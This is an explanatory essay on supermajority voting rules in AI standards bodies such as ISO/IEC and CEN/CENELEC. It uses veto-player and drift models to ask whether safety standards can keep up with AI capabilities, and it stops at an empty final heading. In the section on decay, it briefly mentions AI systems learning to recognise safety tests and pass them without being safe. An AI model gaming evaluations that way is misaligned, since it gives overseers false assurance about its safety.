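# Supermajority amendment rules and whether AI safety standards can keep pace with capabilities

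## What supermajority amendment rules are and which AI standards they govern

A technical standard for AI safety describes the systems its drafters know, and it stays in force while developers release new ones. For example, a committee might finish a standard in 2024 for testing chatbots' answers for harmful content. By 2026, the same companies might sell agents that run code, send messages and make purchases, none of which the 2024 tests cover. Most large standards bodies require the approval of well over half of the voters to revise the standard. The European Commission acknowledged part of this problem in October 2026, when it proposed changing the EU's rules on standard-setting. It argued that the current system can struggle to keep pace with rapid innovation, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

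Under a supermajority rule, a change passes only with a stated share of votes above one half, such as two thirds. If no change passes, the existing text, called the status quo, stays in force. The blocking minority is the smallest group of voters that can stop a change. With 30 voters, a simple majority rule requires 16 votes to pass a change, so 15 voters can block it. A two-thirds rule raises the requirement to 20 votes, so 11 voters can block a change.

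People who argue about supermajority thresholds mostly worry about one of two failures. One is ossification, where a standard is out of date but nobody can in practice revise it. The other is capture, where the companies a standard is meant to bind steer it for their own benefit. A high threshold makes a standard harder to amend, whether a temporary coalition is trying to weaken a good one or others are trying to fix a bad one.

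### Laws, standards and company policies

A legislature's laws bind people whether or not they agree. A standards body's technical standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. A company writes its own safety policy and can rewrite it alone.

European harmonised standards fall between law and voluntary standards. The European standards organisations write them at the Commission's request to support an EU law. The JRC, the Commission's in-house research centre, explains that once the Commission has assessed such a standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider of a high-risk AI system who follows it has a presumption of conformity. The provider may prove compliance some other way, but following the standard is cheaper and safer, so its wording matters nearly as much as the law's.

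An amendment to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, needs a majority of the votes cast in the European Parliament. In the Council, where the governments sit, it needs the support of 55 per cent of the member states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. The Act was published in July 2024 and was amended in 2026 despite these requirements, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date. However, Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real.

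Adopting a text, amending it and withdrawing it are separate decisions, and a body may set a different threshold for each. A minority that blocks a committee's first standard on a subject leaves that subject without a standard, whereas blocking an amendment leaves the old text in place.

### The ISO and IEC ballot

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are federations of national standards bodies. Companies, regulators and researchers take part through their country's body, and only the national bodies vote. ISO/IEC (2026) set out the procedure in the 21st edition of their Directives, the first single set of rules for both organisations' technical work.

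Each committee's participating members are the national bodies that have committed to work on its subject and to vote. Before any ballot, the committee's chair must judge that a draft has consensus, meaning general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The leadership must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition, but may proceed if that fails. If consensus is in doubt, two thirds of the participating members that vote can advance the draft.

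The draft then goes to all national bodies, participating or not, for a 12-week enquiry vote and afterwards, in its final form, for a six-week vote. If it passes the enquiry and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. In each ballot a draft has to meet two conditions:

- at least two thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour;
- no more than one quarter of all votes cast are negative.

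Abstentions do not count, and neither does a negative vote that comes without technical comments.

When all the national bodies voting on a draft are participating members, the one-quarter condition is the only one that matters. If n bodies vote and y of them vote yes, the two-thirds condition is y ≥ 2n/3. The one-quarter condition is n − y ≤ n/4, which is the same as y ≥ 3n/4. Any draft that meets the one-quarter condition therefore also meets the two-thirds condition, and the rule that people usually describe as "two thirds" works as a three-quarters rule. With 40 voters, 27 yes votes would satisfy the two-thirds condition, but the draft needs 30, so 11 no votes can stop it.

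Favourable outside votes can make the two-thirds condition stricter than the limit on negative votes. Suppose 30 participating members split 19 to 11 in favour and 20 other national bodies all vote yes. Only 22 per cent of the 50 votes are negative, but the draft fails because 19 of 30 is less than two thirds. If every outside vote is favourable, the two-thirds condition is the stricter one whenever outside voters number more than a third of the participating members who vote. The participating members, who do the work, can therefore block a draft however outsiders vote.

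Abstentions lower the number of negative votes needed to block a draft. If 10 of the 40 participating members in the earlier example abstain, only 30 votes count and 8 negative votes are enough to block it. ISO and IEC encourage national bodies to abstain when they lack expertise or have no agreed national view. Many might reasonably do so on a subject as new and contested as AI safety, which would leave the outcome to fewer bodies with firmer opinions.

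Revising an existing standard requires the same ballots as creating a new one. So does amending it, which in ISO and IEC's usage means reopening part of the standard and leaving the rest closed to comment. A revision is easier to start, since it needs only a simple majority of the participating members voting, or two thirds if it widens the standard's scope. A simple majority can also withdraw a standard, so on paper a committee can abolish an outdated text more easily than it can repair it. The procedure for corrections offers no shortcut, because it covers only errors and ambiguities introduced by accident and expressly excludes information that has become outdated.

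When a committee sees an urgent market need, it can publish a Publicly Available Specification, which may contain requirements and needs only a simple majority to pass. The specification may not conflict with an existing International Standard, so a committee can use it to fill a gap but not to override a standard that a blocking minority is protecting.

### The European weighted vote

CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, with 34 member countries each. Here too the national members vote and the interested parties do not; each member is supposed to reflect the balance of opinion in its country, according to CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, a guidance note of 2017. The thresholds stand in CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026). Both organisations leave abstentions out, and both combine a count of members with a count of weights:

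- In CEN, a standard needs 55 per cent of the votes cast, from countries with at least 65 per cent of the population of all countries voting. These are the Council's figures for EU legislation.
- In CENELEC, it needs a simple majority of the votes cast and 71 per cent of the weighted votes, with weights running from 3 for Malta and Iceland to 29 for the largest countries.

Which members must reach these figures depends on who requested the standard. The Regulations call the 29 members from the European Economic Area "Blue-type" members. The other five are Britain, Türkiye, Switzerland, Serbia and North Macedonia.

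For ordinary work, CEN and CENELEC first count the votes of all members. If the draft fails, they count only the Blue-type members' votes, and the draft passes if those votes meet the criteria. Because the second count happens only when a draft fails the first, the Blue-type members cannot use it to block a draft that the full membership has approved.

For work that the EU has requested, CEN and CENELEC count votes among the full membership and among Blue-type members at the same time. A draft passes if it wins the Blue-type count, even if it loses the full count. If it wins only the full count, the Technical Board discusses it, and if the board finds no consensus, the Blue-type members decide by a final weighted vote. CEN's *Voting policy* attributes this double counting to a 2022 EU regulation, which CEN and CENELEC changed their rules to satisfy.

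In CEN, three members can block a text that the other 26 support, even if everyone votes. A blocking minority needs more than 35 per cent of the population of the 29 Blue-type countries. Germany and France together have 33.3 per cent, according to the population figures in the Regulations, and adding Austria puts them over the threshold.

Any change to part of a European standard must go through the same procedure as the original, though the Technical Board may shorten the periods in urgent cases. As at ISO and IEC, opening a revision that doesn't change the scope takes only a simple majority. Withdrawal is also easier. The Technical Board is responsible for it in EU-requested work, and if the two counts differ and discussion doesn't resolve the difference, a simple majority of the Blue-type members decides.

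### Consensus with and without a number

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits organisations to develop standards, rather than writing them itself, and sets what they must show before a document can become an American National Standard. ANSI (2025) defines consensus as substantial agreement among the directly and materially interested parties, which means "more than a simple majority, but not necessarily unanimity". The developer must consider all objections and try to resolve them. ANSI gives a two-thirds vote, with a majority of the voting group taking part, as an example of a suitable test, but a developer may propose another. Consensus is required for revision and withdrawal as well as first approval, so the asymmetry at ISO and IEC has no obvious parallel here.

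The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the technical standards of the internet, has no voting threshold. Its working groups decide by "rough consensus", and the chair determines whether they have it. Under its guidelines, which *Making Decisions in the IETF* (Nottingham and Resnick, 2026) quotes at length, 51 per cent of a working group is too little for rough consensus and 99 per cent is more than enough. Nottingham and Resnick present their text as a description of existing practice, though it is a proposal that the IETF has not adopted. They point out that because anyone may join an IETF discussion, a vote would favour whoever brought the most people. The chair instead weighs objections on their merits. A sound, unanswered objection can hold up a document even if only one participant raises it, but a large group cannot block one without explaining why. A minority can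 therefore still block a document, but nobody can compute in advance how large it must be.

| Body | Who decides | Needed to approve or amend | What can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | National bodies | Two thirds of participating members voting, and at most one quarter of all votes negative | More than a quarter of all votes, or more than a third of participating members' votes |
| CEN | National members | 55% of votes and 65% of population | More than 45% of votes, or countries with more than 35% of population |
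| CENELEC | National members | Simple majority of votes and 71% of weighted votes | Half of votes, or more than 29% of weighted votes |
| ANSI-accredited developers | A group of interested parties | Each developer's own test; two thirds is ANSI's example | More than a third, under that example |
| IETF | The working group's chair | Rough consensus, no number | An objection the chair upholds |

*For EU-requested work, CEN and CENELEC apply their figures to the Blue-type members as well, and that count prevails.*

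### Which AI texts fall under which rule

The best-known international AI standards come from a joint subcommittee of ISO and IEC. ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, defines AI vocabulary. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles and checks an organisation uses to control how it develops and uses AI. Both standards fall under the two-thirds and one-quarter conditions, and each country has one vote in joint committees even if it belongs to both organisations. European versions are partly subject to the same arrangement, because CEN and CENELEC leave the periodic review of ISO and IEC documents they have adopted, such as ISO/IEC 22989, to ISO and IEC.

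CEN and CENELEC's Joint Technical Committee 21 develops the European standards for the AI Act in response to a formal Commission request, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*. Double counting therefore applies, and the votes of the Blue-type members decide the result. A joint committee's drafts follow the rules of whichever organisation leads on the item. The first of the AI Act standards to appear, EN 18286, covers quality management for AI providers; CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026. The catalogue entry, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists it as a CEN standard, which suggests that the thresholds of 55 and 65 per cent apply. Others are still being developed, including a cybersecurity standard whose draft went to enquiry in May 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN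 18282*.

Normally, the committee may skip the final vote only if a draft passes the enquiry and the committee accepts no technical changes. It has had one exemption from this rule. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional and temporary measure to publish delayed AI standards sooner, under which a draft needs only a positive enquiry vote and comments are left for the next version. The measure removes a ballot but doesn't change the share of votes a draft needs.

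Several of the texts most directly relevant to the most capable AI systems fall under none of these rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set out which dangerous capabilities each company tests for and which safeguards it adds when it finds them. Each company can change its own framework without a vote by competitors, national standards bodies or regulators. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which covers the large models behind chatbots and agents, is not a standard either. Independent experts drafted it in a process organised by the Commission's AI Office, the Commission endorsed it, and each developer chooses whether to sign.

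Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models can rely on the code to show compliance until a harmonised standard covers those models. If CEN and CENELEC write that standard at the Commission's request, the rules for the largest models will move from a text with no voting threshold to one that three national members can block.

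## How a voting threshold holds a standard in place

Whether a voting threshold keeps a standard in force depends on the voters' preferences as well as the voting rule. Three members of CEN can form a blocking minority against a European standard, but they won't block an amendment that all three favour. The usual method for analysing rules and preferences together comes from George Tsebelis, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, and is neutral between rigid and flexible rules.

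*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) defines veto players as the individuals or bodies whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo, such as the US House, the Senate and the president. A standards committee that decides by vote is a single veto player made up of many people, but if it requires unanimity, every member is a veto player.

His other two terms describe texts. The winset of the status quo contains every alternative that could pass because enough voters prefer it to the status quo. The core contains every position whose winset is empty, meaning that no permitted coalition can replace it once it is in force. Tsebelis (2025), in *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity*, warns that lawyers use "core" differently, for the articles a constitution forbids anyone to amend. His core depends on preferences as well as rules, so it can grow or shrink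 while the rules stay the same.

### Nine members and one standard

Suppose a committee has to choose how strict a safety standard should be, on a scale where higher numbers are stricter. Its nine members prefer levels 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90, and each favours whichever of two options is closer to their own level.

If the standard stands at 30 and someone proposes 45, the halfway point is 37.5. Everyone whose preferred level is above that votes yes, which makes six members, from 40 to 90. The proposal passes if the committee needs six votes and fails if it needs seven. Repeating the exercise for every possible proposal gives the winset of 30:

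- If five votes are enough, anything between 30 and 70 can replace it.
- If a change needs six votes, only levels between 30 and 50 can.
- If it needs seven, the winset is empty, because only six members want anything stricter than 30 and only two want anything laxer.

The pivotal voter is the member whose support decides whether a proposal reaches the threshold. When a change needs six of the nine votes, the pivotal voter for a stricter standard is the sixth member counting from the strictest, who prefers 40. For a laxer standard, it is the sixth counting from the most lenient, who prefers 60. The core is the range from 40 to 60, because at any level in it fewer than six members want a stricter standard and fewer than six want a laxer one. In general, if a change needs k of n votes, the core runs from the preferred level of the (n − k + 1)th most lenient member to that of the kth.

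| Votes needed | Smallest blocking group | Core |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (simple majority) | 5 | 50 only |
| 6 | 4 | 40 to 60 |
| 7 | 3 | 30 to 70 |
| 8 | 2 | 20 to 80 |
| 9 (unanimity) | 1 | 10 to 90 |

Tsebelis finds the same pattern with seven legislators on a line. When five must agree, the core runs from the third legislator to the fifth, and when six must agree, it runs from the second to the sixth. If the nine members of this committee are national bodies and all participating members, the ISO and IEC conditions would put it in the seven-vote row, because three negative votes are more than a quarter and defeat the draft.

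In the seven-vote row, a standard at 35 stays in force although six of the nine members want it stricter, and so does a standard at 65 that six members want laxer. This status quo bias can protect both lax and strict standards. In *Veto Players* (2002), Tsebelis declines to call it good or bad, because people who dislike the status quo will want a system that can change quickly and people who like it will want the opposite. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000), he notes that political scientists mostly want governments that can adapt to new conditions, while economists mostly want governments that can credibly promise to leave the rules alone.

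A position outside the core can change, but it may not, because the members are busy or nobody drafts an amendment. In *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, Tsebelis (2021) therefore predicts that significant amendments will be rare in countries with strict amendment rules, and that countries with loose rules will vary, with many amendments in some and few in others. He tests this prediction on 94 democracies.

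### What makes the core larger

A higher threshold widens the core, as the table shows. The clearest real case that Tsebelis offers is one where the threshold was lowered. Until 1987 the governments of what is now the European Union mostly decided by unanimity, so each of them was a veto player. The Single European Act then brought qualified majority voting into use, and within five years the governments had passed hundreds of pieces of legislation and completed the single market. This fits the theory, but governments that agreed to give up their vetoes presumably wanted the single market already, so it is hard to attribute all of this to the voting rule.

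Wider disagreement widens the core, just as a higher threshold does. Suppose the nine members were half as divided, preferring 30, 35, 40 and so on up to 70. With six votes needed, the core would shrink to between 45 and 55. With seven, it would run from 40 to 60, the same range as the original committee has with six. Anyone who compares two bodies by their thresholds alone is assuming that their members disagree to the same degree.

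The core also depends on whether members vote separately. Mussel's dissertation on constitutional amendments, *Consensus or Deadlock at the Last Gate*, counts veto players by combining the decision rule with the party system, because the same threshold can require the consent of one party in one country and several in another. If the four most lenient of the nine members agreed to vote together, following the one who prefers 20, no stricter text could reach six votes without them. The core would then stretch from 20 to 60, even though neither the rule nor anyone's preferences had changed.

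Adding a veto player enlarges the core only if that player's preferred standard lies outside it. Suppose a change needs the approval of a supervisory board as well as six of the nine votes. If the board prefers 55, its veto changes nothing, since 55 is inside the existing core. Tsebelis says that the other veto players have "absorbed" such a player. If the board prefers 80, the core grows to cover everything from 40 to 80, because the board will veto attempts to lower a strict standard. Tsebelis gives the example of the French president, whose signature on government decrees is a formality only when he belongs to the parliamentary majority. President Mitterrand refused to sign the decrees of a right-wing majority, which then had to pass the same measures through parliament as ordinary laws.

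Adding a condition for amendment never shrinks the core, whatever the preferences are. CEN has a population requirement on top of the required share of votes, so the core is at least as large as it would be under either requirement alone. Adding an alternative route to amendment never enlarges the core, again for any preferences. CEN's second count of Blue-type votes in ordinary work is such a route, so it can only shrink the core or leave it unchanged.

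Some voting rules require a supermajority in practice without stating one. Tsebelis points to bodies that need a majority of all their members, present or not, so that an absence works as a vote against. If a quarter of the members are away, a majority of the whole membership is two thirds of those present, and if half are away, it is all of them. ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC avoid this by leaving abstentions out of the count. But a member who votes against everything has a similar effect, which no counting rule removes. If one of nine members opposes every change on principle, a committee that needs six votes has to find them among the other eight.

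### When preferences move

So far, the members' preferred levels have been fixed. Suppose instead that the standard stays at 50 while every member's preferred level rises by 10 a year, as might happen if each new generation of AI systems led all nine to conclude that testing had to be tighter.

Under majority rule the committee can raise the standard at once, because the median member, who preferred 50 at the start, immediately wants more. If six votes are needed, nothing can pass until the member who started at 40 wants more than 50, which takes a year. With seven votes it takes two years, and under unanimity the committee has to wait four years for its most lenient member.

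The first revision may also fall short of what most members want. After 18 months the median member prefers 65, while the pivotal voter under the six-vote rule prefers 55. The current standard of 50 is 5 below the pivotal voter's preferred level, so that voter will accept a new level up to 5 above it, and nothing stricter than 60 can pass. Callander and Krehbiel (2012), in *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*, give the general formula for a legislature in which the median member makes the proposals. When the status quo lies below the core, the new level is the smaller of the median's preferred level and twice the pivotal voter's preferred level minus the status quo. Here that is the smaller of 65 and 2 × 55 − 50, so the committee adopts 60.

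In Callander and Krehbiel's model of policy drift, a text's wording stays fixed but its effect changes, because the outcome is the policy plus the state of the world, and the state of the world shifts. A chatbot standard might deliver a protection level of 50 when it is published and 35 after 18 months, once agents are on sale. If the members' preferences about protection haven't changed, the pivotal voter still wants 40 and will accept up to 45, while the median wants 50. Every distance is the same as before, so the vote is the same whether the members have become more demanding or the text has become less effective.

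Small drifts go uncorrected because, inside the core, any drift benefits at least one member whose vote is needed to correct it. If protection slips from 50 to 45, the member who prefers 40 is better off and has no reason to help restore it. Callander and Krehbiel show that legislators who dislike uncertainty would all gain from promising in advance to correct drift in either direction, but that whoever benefits from the drift when it comes will break the promise.

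Suppose all preferences rise together and the committee revises the standard whenever it can. Once the pivotal voter's preferred level exceeds the existing standard, each further rise in that level allows an equal rise in the standard. The standard then trails the median by a constant gap, equal to the distance between the median and the pivotal voter. That gap is 10 points under the six-vote rule, 20 under the seven-vote rule and 40 under unanimity. If preferences rise by 10 points a year, the lags are one, two and four years. If they rise by 20 points a year, the gaps are the same and the lags are half as long. Under these conditions, faster change does not by itself make a supermajority rule worse at keeping up.

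The lag grows without limit only if the members spread apart or enough of them stay put to block a change. Suppose the four most lenient members never change their minds while the other five move up by 10 a year. Under the six-vote rule, the pivotal voter is one of the four and stays at 40. The standard therefore stays at 50, although after three years the median member wants 80. If only three members stay put, they are too few to block a change, so the pivotal voter is among those who move and the lag returns to 10 points.

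In Tsebelis's version of this, a large shift in the opinion of a seven-member legislature allows little or no constitutional change. The three legislators on the right move far beyond the old political spectrum, while the two on the left do not move. If a change needs six votes, the second legislator from the left has to agree, and since that legislator's opinion is the same as before, nothing can change. If it needs five, the third legislator decides. That legislator has moved a little, so only a status quo between the legislator's old and new positions becomes open to amendment.

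The same problem develops more slowly when members' positions spread apart. Suppose all nine members move up at speeds proportional to their starting points, so that the pivotal voter, who starts at 40, rises by 8 a year and the median member, who starts at 50, rises by 10. The gap between them grows by 2 points a year, from 10 at the start to 30 after ten years. Anyone who only counted revisions would think the committee was keeping up, because it still revises its standard regularly.

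Conversely, if every member's preferred level fell by 10 a year, perhaps because governments had come to care more about growth than about testing, a supermajority rule would keep the standard stricter than the median member wanted, by the same margins. These margins measure the distance between the standard and what members want, which may be well short of what the technology requires. If members are slow to notice new risks, that delay adds to the one the voting rule creates.

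### Change that hurts every member

Some standards go out of date in a way that benefits no one. A test that AI systems have learned to recognise and pass without being safe wastes the lenient members' money and falsely reassures the strict ones. Callander and Martin (2016), in *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay*, call this kind of change decay and distinguish it from drift that moves a policy towards some people's preferences and away from others'. They compare two historical cases. Inflation erodes a minimum wage fixed in dollars, which employers welcome, so legislators deadlock over correcting it. When cars filled American cities in the early 20th century, many children were killed, which nobody wanted, and legislators rewrote the traffic laws.

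In the model, players disagree about a policy's position, but all of them want its quality, which falls over time, to be high. One player proposes to restore the quality while shifting the position in a direction a second player dislikes. The second player can refuse, but accepts as long as the shift is less bad for them than keeping the decayed policy. Even a policy in the middle of the core can therefore change once it has decayed.

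Suppose the standard for the nine members is at 50 and its test has stopped working, and that every member dislikes the broken test as much as a standard 5 points further from their preferred level. A strict member who drafts the repair can raise the level to 55 in the same text. The member who prefers 10 was 40 points away from the old standard and counts the broken test as another 5. The new standard is 45 points away with a working test, so that member has no reason to object, and the change can pass even under unanimity. A lenient drafter could use the same repair to lower the level to 45.

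In the simplest version of the model, the players repair decay as soon as it appears. Callander and Martin find that this immediate repair stops when one player notices the decay before the other. Offers then fail and the damage builds up. This is more likely when the decay is slow, because the players respond immediately to a sudden crisis.

### The power of whoever writes the proposal

Whoever drafts the amendment chooses which text in the winset the others vote on. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) give the classic analysis in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. An official, such as a school superintendent, wants the largest possible budget and has the sole right to propose one. Voters can approve the proposal or fall back on a budget fixed by law. They cannot hold out for the amount the median voter wants, because the official will not propose it. The official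 asks for the largest sum that at least half of them prefer to the fallback, and the worse the fallback is, the larger that sum becomes.

Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that proposes to replace a bridge. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis suggests that, if a new bridge is worth building, its best size doesn't depend on the condition of the old one. In their model, the more dilapidated the old bridge, the more the department can spend. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters approve a new one that they all consider too expensive.

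An outdated safety standard is a fallback of this kind. If the nine members' preferences rise by 10 a year and nobody revises the standard, the drafter's room grows quickly. Under the six-vote rule:

| Time since the standard was set at 50 | Pivotal voter prefers | Median member prefers | Strictest text that can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50 | 60 | No change can pass |
| 18 months | 55 | 65 | 60 |
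| 2 years | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| 3 years | 70 | 80 | 90 |

After three years, the strictest member could propose a standard of 90 and get it passed, although the median member prefers 80. The pivotal voter would propose 70. The most lenient member, who by then prefers 40, would propose nothing, so the standard would stay at 50 if only that member could make proposals.

Tsebelis observes that this power shrinks as the status quo becomes harder to change, since a small winset leaves the drafter few options. Under the seven-vote rule, the strictest text that could pass after three years is 70. A high threshold therefore limits what a drafter can pass, but it also delays the correction. Frequent revision limits the drafter too, because if a committee amends its standard as soon as the pivotal voter allows, the fallback never gets bad enough for the drafter to use it as a threat.

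The right to amend a proposal weakens the drafter further. Callander and Krehbiel point out that their result also holds if the median member has no monopoly on proposals, provided somebody on the far side of the median from the status quo can make them too. At ISO and IEC, national bodies send comments during the enquiry and the committee can change the draft in response, so the drafter's control is limited at that stage. In the final ballot, national bodies vote yes or no on a finished text, which is much closer to the situation Romer and Rosenthal had in mind.

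### What the example assumes

The example puts everything on one scale. A real standard also covers who does the testing, what a company must disclose and how much the work may cost. Tsebelis shows that with two or more such dimensions a simple majority usually has no core, meaning that some majority always prefers another text to the one in force, and the committee could keep changing it forever. Supermajority rules can still produce a core in two dimensions, and it grows with the threshold as before. More dimensions also let members trade a concession on one matter for a promise on another. Tsebelis leaves such promises out because allowing them makes almost any outcome acceptable to somebody. Buying votes with money would raise the same difficulty.

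It also assumes that the drafter knows everyone's preferences. After 18 months, a drafter who thought the pivotal voter preferred 56, when the voter actually preferred 55, might propose 62. Only five members would vote for it, so the proposal would fail and the standard would stay at 50, even though a proposal of 60 could have passed.

Members in the example vote sincerely, for the proposal or the existing text, whichever is closer to the standard they want. A member who expects a better proposal later might vote down an improvement today, and a committee of such members would amend the standard more slowly than these figures suggest.

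Finally, the example so far has treated meetings as free and instant. Suppose instead that the committee needs six votes, meets once a year and lets its median member write the proposals. After one year the pivotal voter prefers the current standard of 50, so nothing passes. After two years the pivotal voter accepts anything up to 70, which is the median member's preference, so the standard rises to 70. Nothing passes in the third year, and in the fourth the standard rises to 90. The gap between the standard and the median member's preference is zero just after each revision and grows to almost 20 points just before the next. It averages 10 points, as it did when the committee revised continuously. Infrequent meetings therefore make the lag uneven but don't increase its average. Slow procedures do increase it, because members' preferences keep moving while a draft is out for a vote. The enquiry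 and final ballots at ISO and IEC take 18 weeks in total, during which these nine members' preferences would have moved by about 3.5 points.

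## The case for making safety standards hard to change

A high threshold delays bad revisions as well as good ones. People who want safety standards to be hard to change mostly fear revisions made under competitive pressure. If companies are racing to release new systems and each government wants its own companies to win, a narrow majority of a committee might vote to relax the tests. Any company can relax its own safety policy without a vote, so a shared standard is most useful if it stays in place when companies weaken their own policies.

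The theory behind this position comes mainly from constitutional economics, which studies what decision rules people would choose before they know what they will be deciding.

### The cost of being outvoted

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock helped to found the field with *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In its chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they ask which voting rule a person would choose for a group they belong to. That person faces two costs:

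- External costs are what they expect to lose when others make decisions against their interests. These costs fall as the threshold rises and reach zero at unanimity, because nobody has to accept a decision that harms them.
- Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise with the threshold, and steeply near unanimity. At a low threshold, a coalition can ignore a member who demands too much and find another vote elsewhere. When it needs everyone, each member can hold out for better terms.

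The best threshold minimizes the sum of the external and decision costs. Buchanan and Tullock draw the two curves without giving formulas, so the functions here are illustrative. Suppose changing a standard takes k votes out of nine, the external cost is (9 − k)², and the decision cost is a × k², where a is higher when bargaining and delay are more burdensome. Raising k slightly lowers the external cost at a rate of 2(9 − k) and raises the decision cost at a rate of 2ak. The total is lowest where these rates are equal, at k = 9/(1 + a).

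| Votes needed | External cost | Decision cost (a = 0.5) | Total (a = 0.5) | Total (a = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 12.5 | 28.5 | 41 |
| 6 | 9 | 18 | 27 | 45 |
| 7 | 4 | 24.5 | 28.5 | 53 |
| 8 | 1 | 32 | 33 | 65 |
| 9 | 0 | 40.5 | 40.5 | 81 |

With a = 0.5, the best threshold is six votes. With a = 1, it falls to 4.5, so a committee that wants at least a majority would choose five. The best threshold is therefore lower when delay is more harmful, which supports the argument that AI standards must change quickly.

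Supporters of high thresholds can reply that AI also raises the external cost, which is the harm from bad amendments. If that harm doubles, the external cost becomes 2(9 − k)², and with a = 0.5 the best threshold rises from 6 to 7.2. If the harm from delay also doubles, the best threshold returns to 6. Rousseau proposed in 1762 that graver questions should require votes closer to unanimity and that more urgent questions should require smaller majorities, two rules that Pongou and Tondji (2020) quote in *Political Design Meets Policy Complexity*. AI safety is both grave and urgent, so the two rules conflict.

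Buchanan and Tullock themselves favour near-unanimity when a decision could severely harm an individual. In their example, American zoning, a board may need the agreement of nearly all the neighbouring owners to change the permitted use of a plot. Those owners can protect themselves because they have a say, whereas most people whom an unsafe AI system might harm have no vote on a standards committee. A seven-vote rule protects them only if at least three members vote with their interests in mind.

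The model also depends on members not knowing whether they will usually win or lose. Buchanan and Tullock concede that it has little relevance to a society split into permanent groups, one of which has a clear advantage when the rules are chosen. A country with several leading AI developers can probably predict which side it will take on the cost of testing. They answer that coalitions don't last if people can move between groups. Similarly, a country that leads in AI today may be a buyer of foreign systems in ten years, but that is a long time compared with the life of an AI standard.

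Even the idea of a single best threshold assumes something about the shape of the cost curves. *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* points out that if the total-cost curve isn't convex, the best choice may be unanimity or no collective decision at all, and several thresholds may be equally good. For example, suppose six of nine members would gain from a laxer standard and three would suffer. Raising the threshold from five votes to six makes agreement harder without protecting the three, because the other six can still pass the change. Raising it to seven gives the three a veto.

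### When losses are larger than gains

Simple majority rule is a natural starting point if a bad change does as much harm as a good change does good. Douglas Rae proved in 1969 that it is the best rule in symmetric settings, according to *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority*, a paper on voting experiments. Anyone arguing for a higher threshold therefore has to explain what makes safety standards asymmetric.

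One possible reason to require a supermajority is that a change may hurt each member who loses from it more than it helps each member who gains. Suppose each member who benefits gains G and each member who suffers loses L. If a share s of the members benefits, the change does more good than harm overall when sG > (1 − s)L, or s > L/(L + G). The right threshold is therefore one half if gains and losses are equal, two thirds if losses are twice as large as gains, and three quarters if they are three times as large. ISO and IEC require three quarters when all the voters are participating members.

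This argument is a good reason to make a standard hard to loosen, because a laxer test might save each company some money while exposing others to much larger losses. It is a poor reason to make the standard hard to tighten, since a stricter test costs companies money but spares others the larger harm. The bodies that write AI standards apply the same threshold to loosening and tightening, so anyone who defends their rules on these grounds must also show that unnecessary strictness causes large losses.

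### Stopping endless replacement

Another argument for supermajority rules builds on Tsebelis's point that a simple majority may keep changing a text forever. Suppose nine members are choosing whether a standard should focus on outside testing, public disclosure or incident reporting. Three members rank them in that order, three prefer disclosure, then reporting, then testing, and three prefer reporting, then testing, then disclosure. Testing beats disclosure, disclosure beats reporting, and reporting beats testing, each by six votes to three. Whichever option is in force, a majority prefers another, and companies would have to redo their compliance work after each change.

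The economists Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff showed in 1988 how a higher threshold can prevent this. They consider voters who disagree on n separate matters and prefer whichever text is closer to their own ideal. They then take the average of all the voters' ideal texts and ask how many voters could prefer some other text to it. Under their conditions, the share is never more than

1 − (n/(n + 1))ⁿ

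The limit is 50 per cent with one matter in dispute, 55.6 per cent with two and 57.8 per cent with three, and it stays below 63.3 per cent however many are added. A rule requiring 64 per cent therefore always leaves at least one text that no amendment can defeat. Once the committee adopts such a text, it stops replacing one text with another.

The main condition in the 1988 version is that the density of voters midway between any two positions must be at least the average of the densities at those positions, so opinion cannot form separate camps with a gap between them. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) extended the result to a much wider range of distributions, including a bell curve, and found that 64 per cent was still enough.

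The nine members in the example do form separate camps, and a two-thirds rule would not prevent a cycle. Each winning coalition has six of the nine votes, or 66.7 per cent, so the committee could cycle through the options indefinitely unless it required seven votes. A real committee might divide similarly among countries with large AI developers, countries that mostly buy AI systems and countries that want strict regulation. Caplin and Nalebuff also treat voters as a continuous mass, which only approximates a committee with a few dozen members.

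The majority needed for a stable result also depends on the amendment procedure. Pongou and Tondji compare a single vote between a proposal and the status quo with a procedure in which sponsors can amend or withdraw a proposal before the final vote. With three alternatives and some voters indifferent between them, the single vote needs about a two-thirds majority to guarantee a stable result, but the longer procedure needs only a simple majority. If no voter is indifferent, a simple majority is enough in the longer procedure however complex the decision is. ISO and IEC also allow changes to a draft before the final ballot, so the fear of endless replacement is a weaker reason for a high threshold there than the example suggests.

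### Promises that companies can rely on

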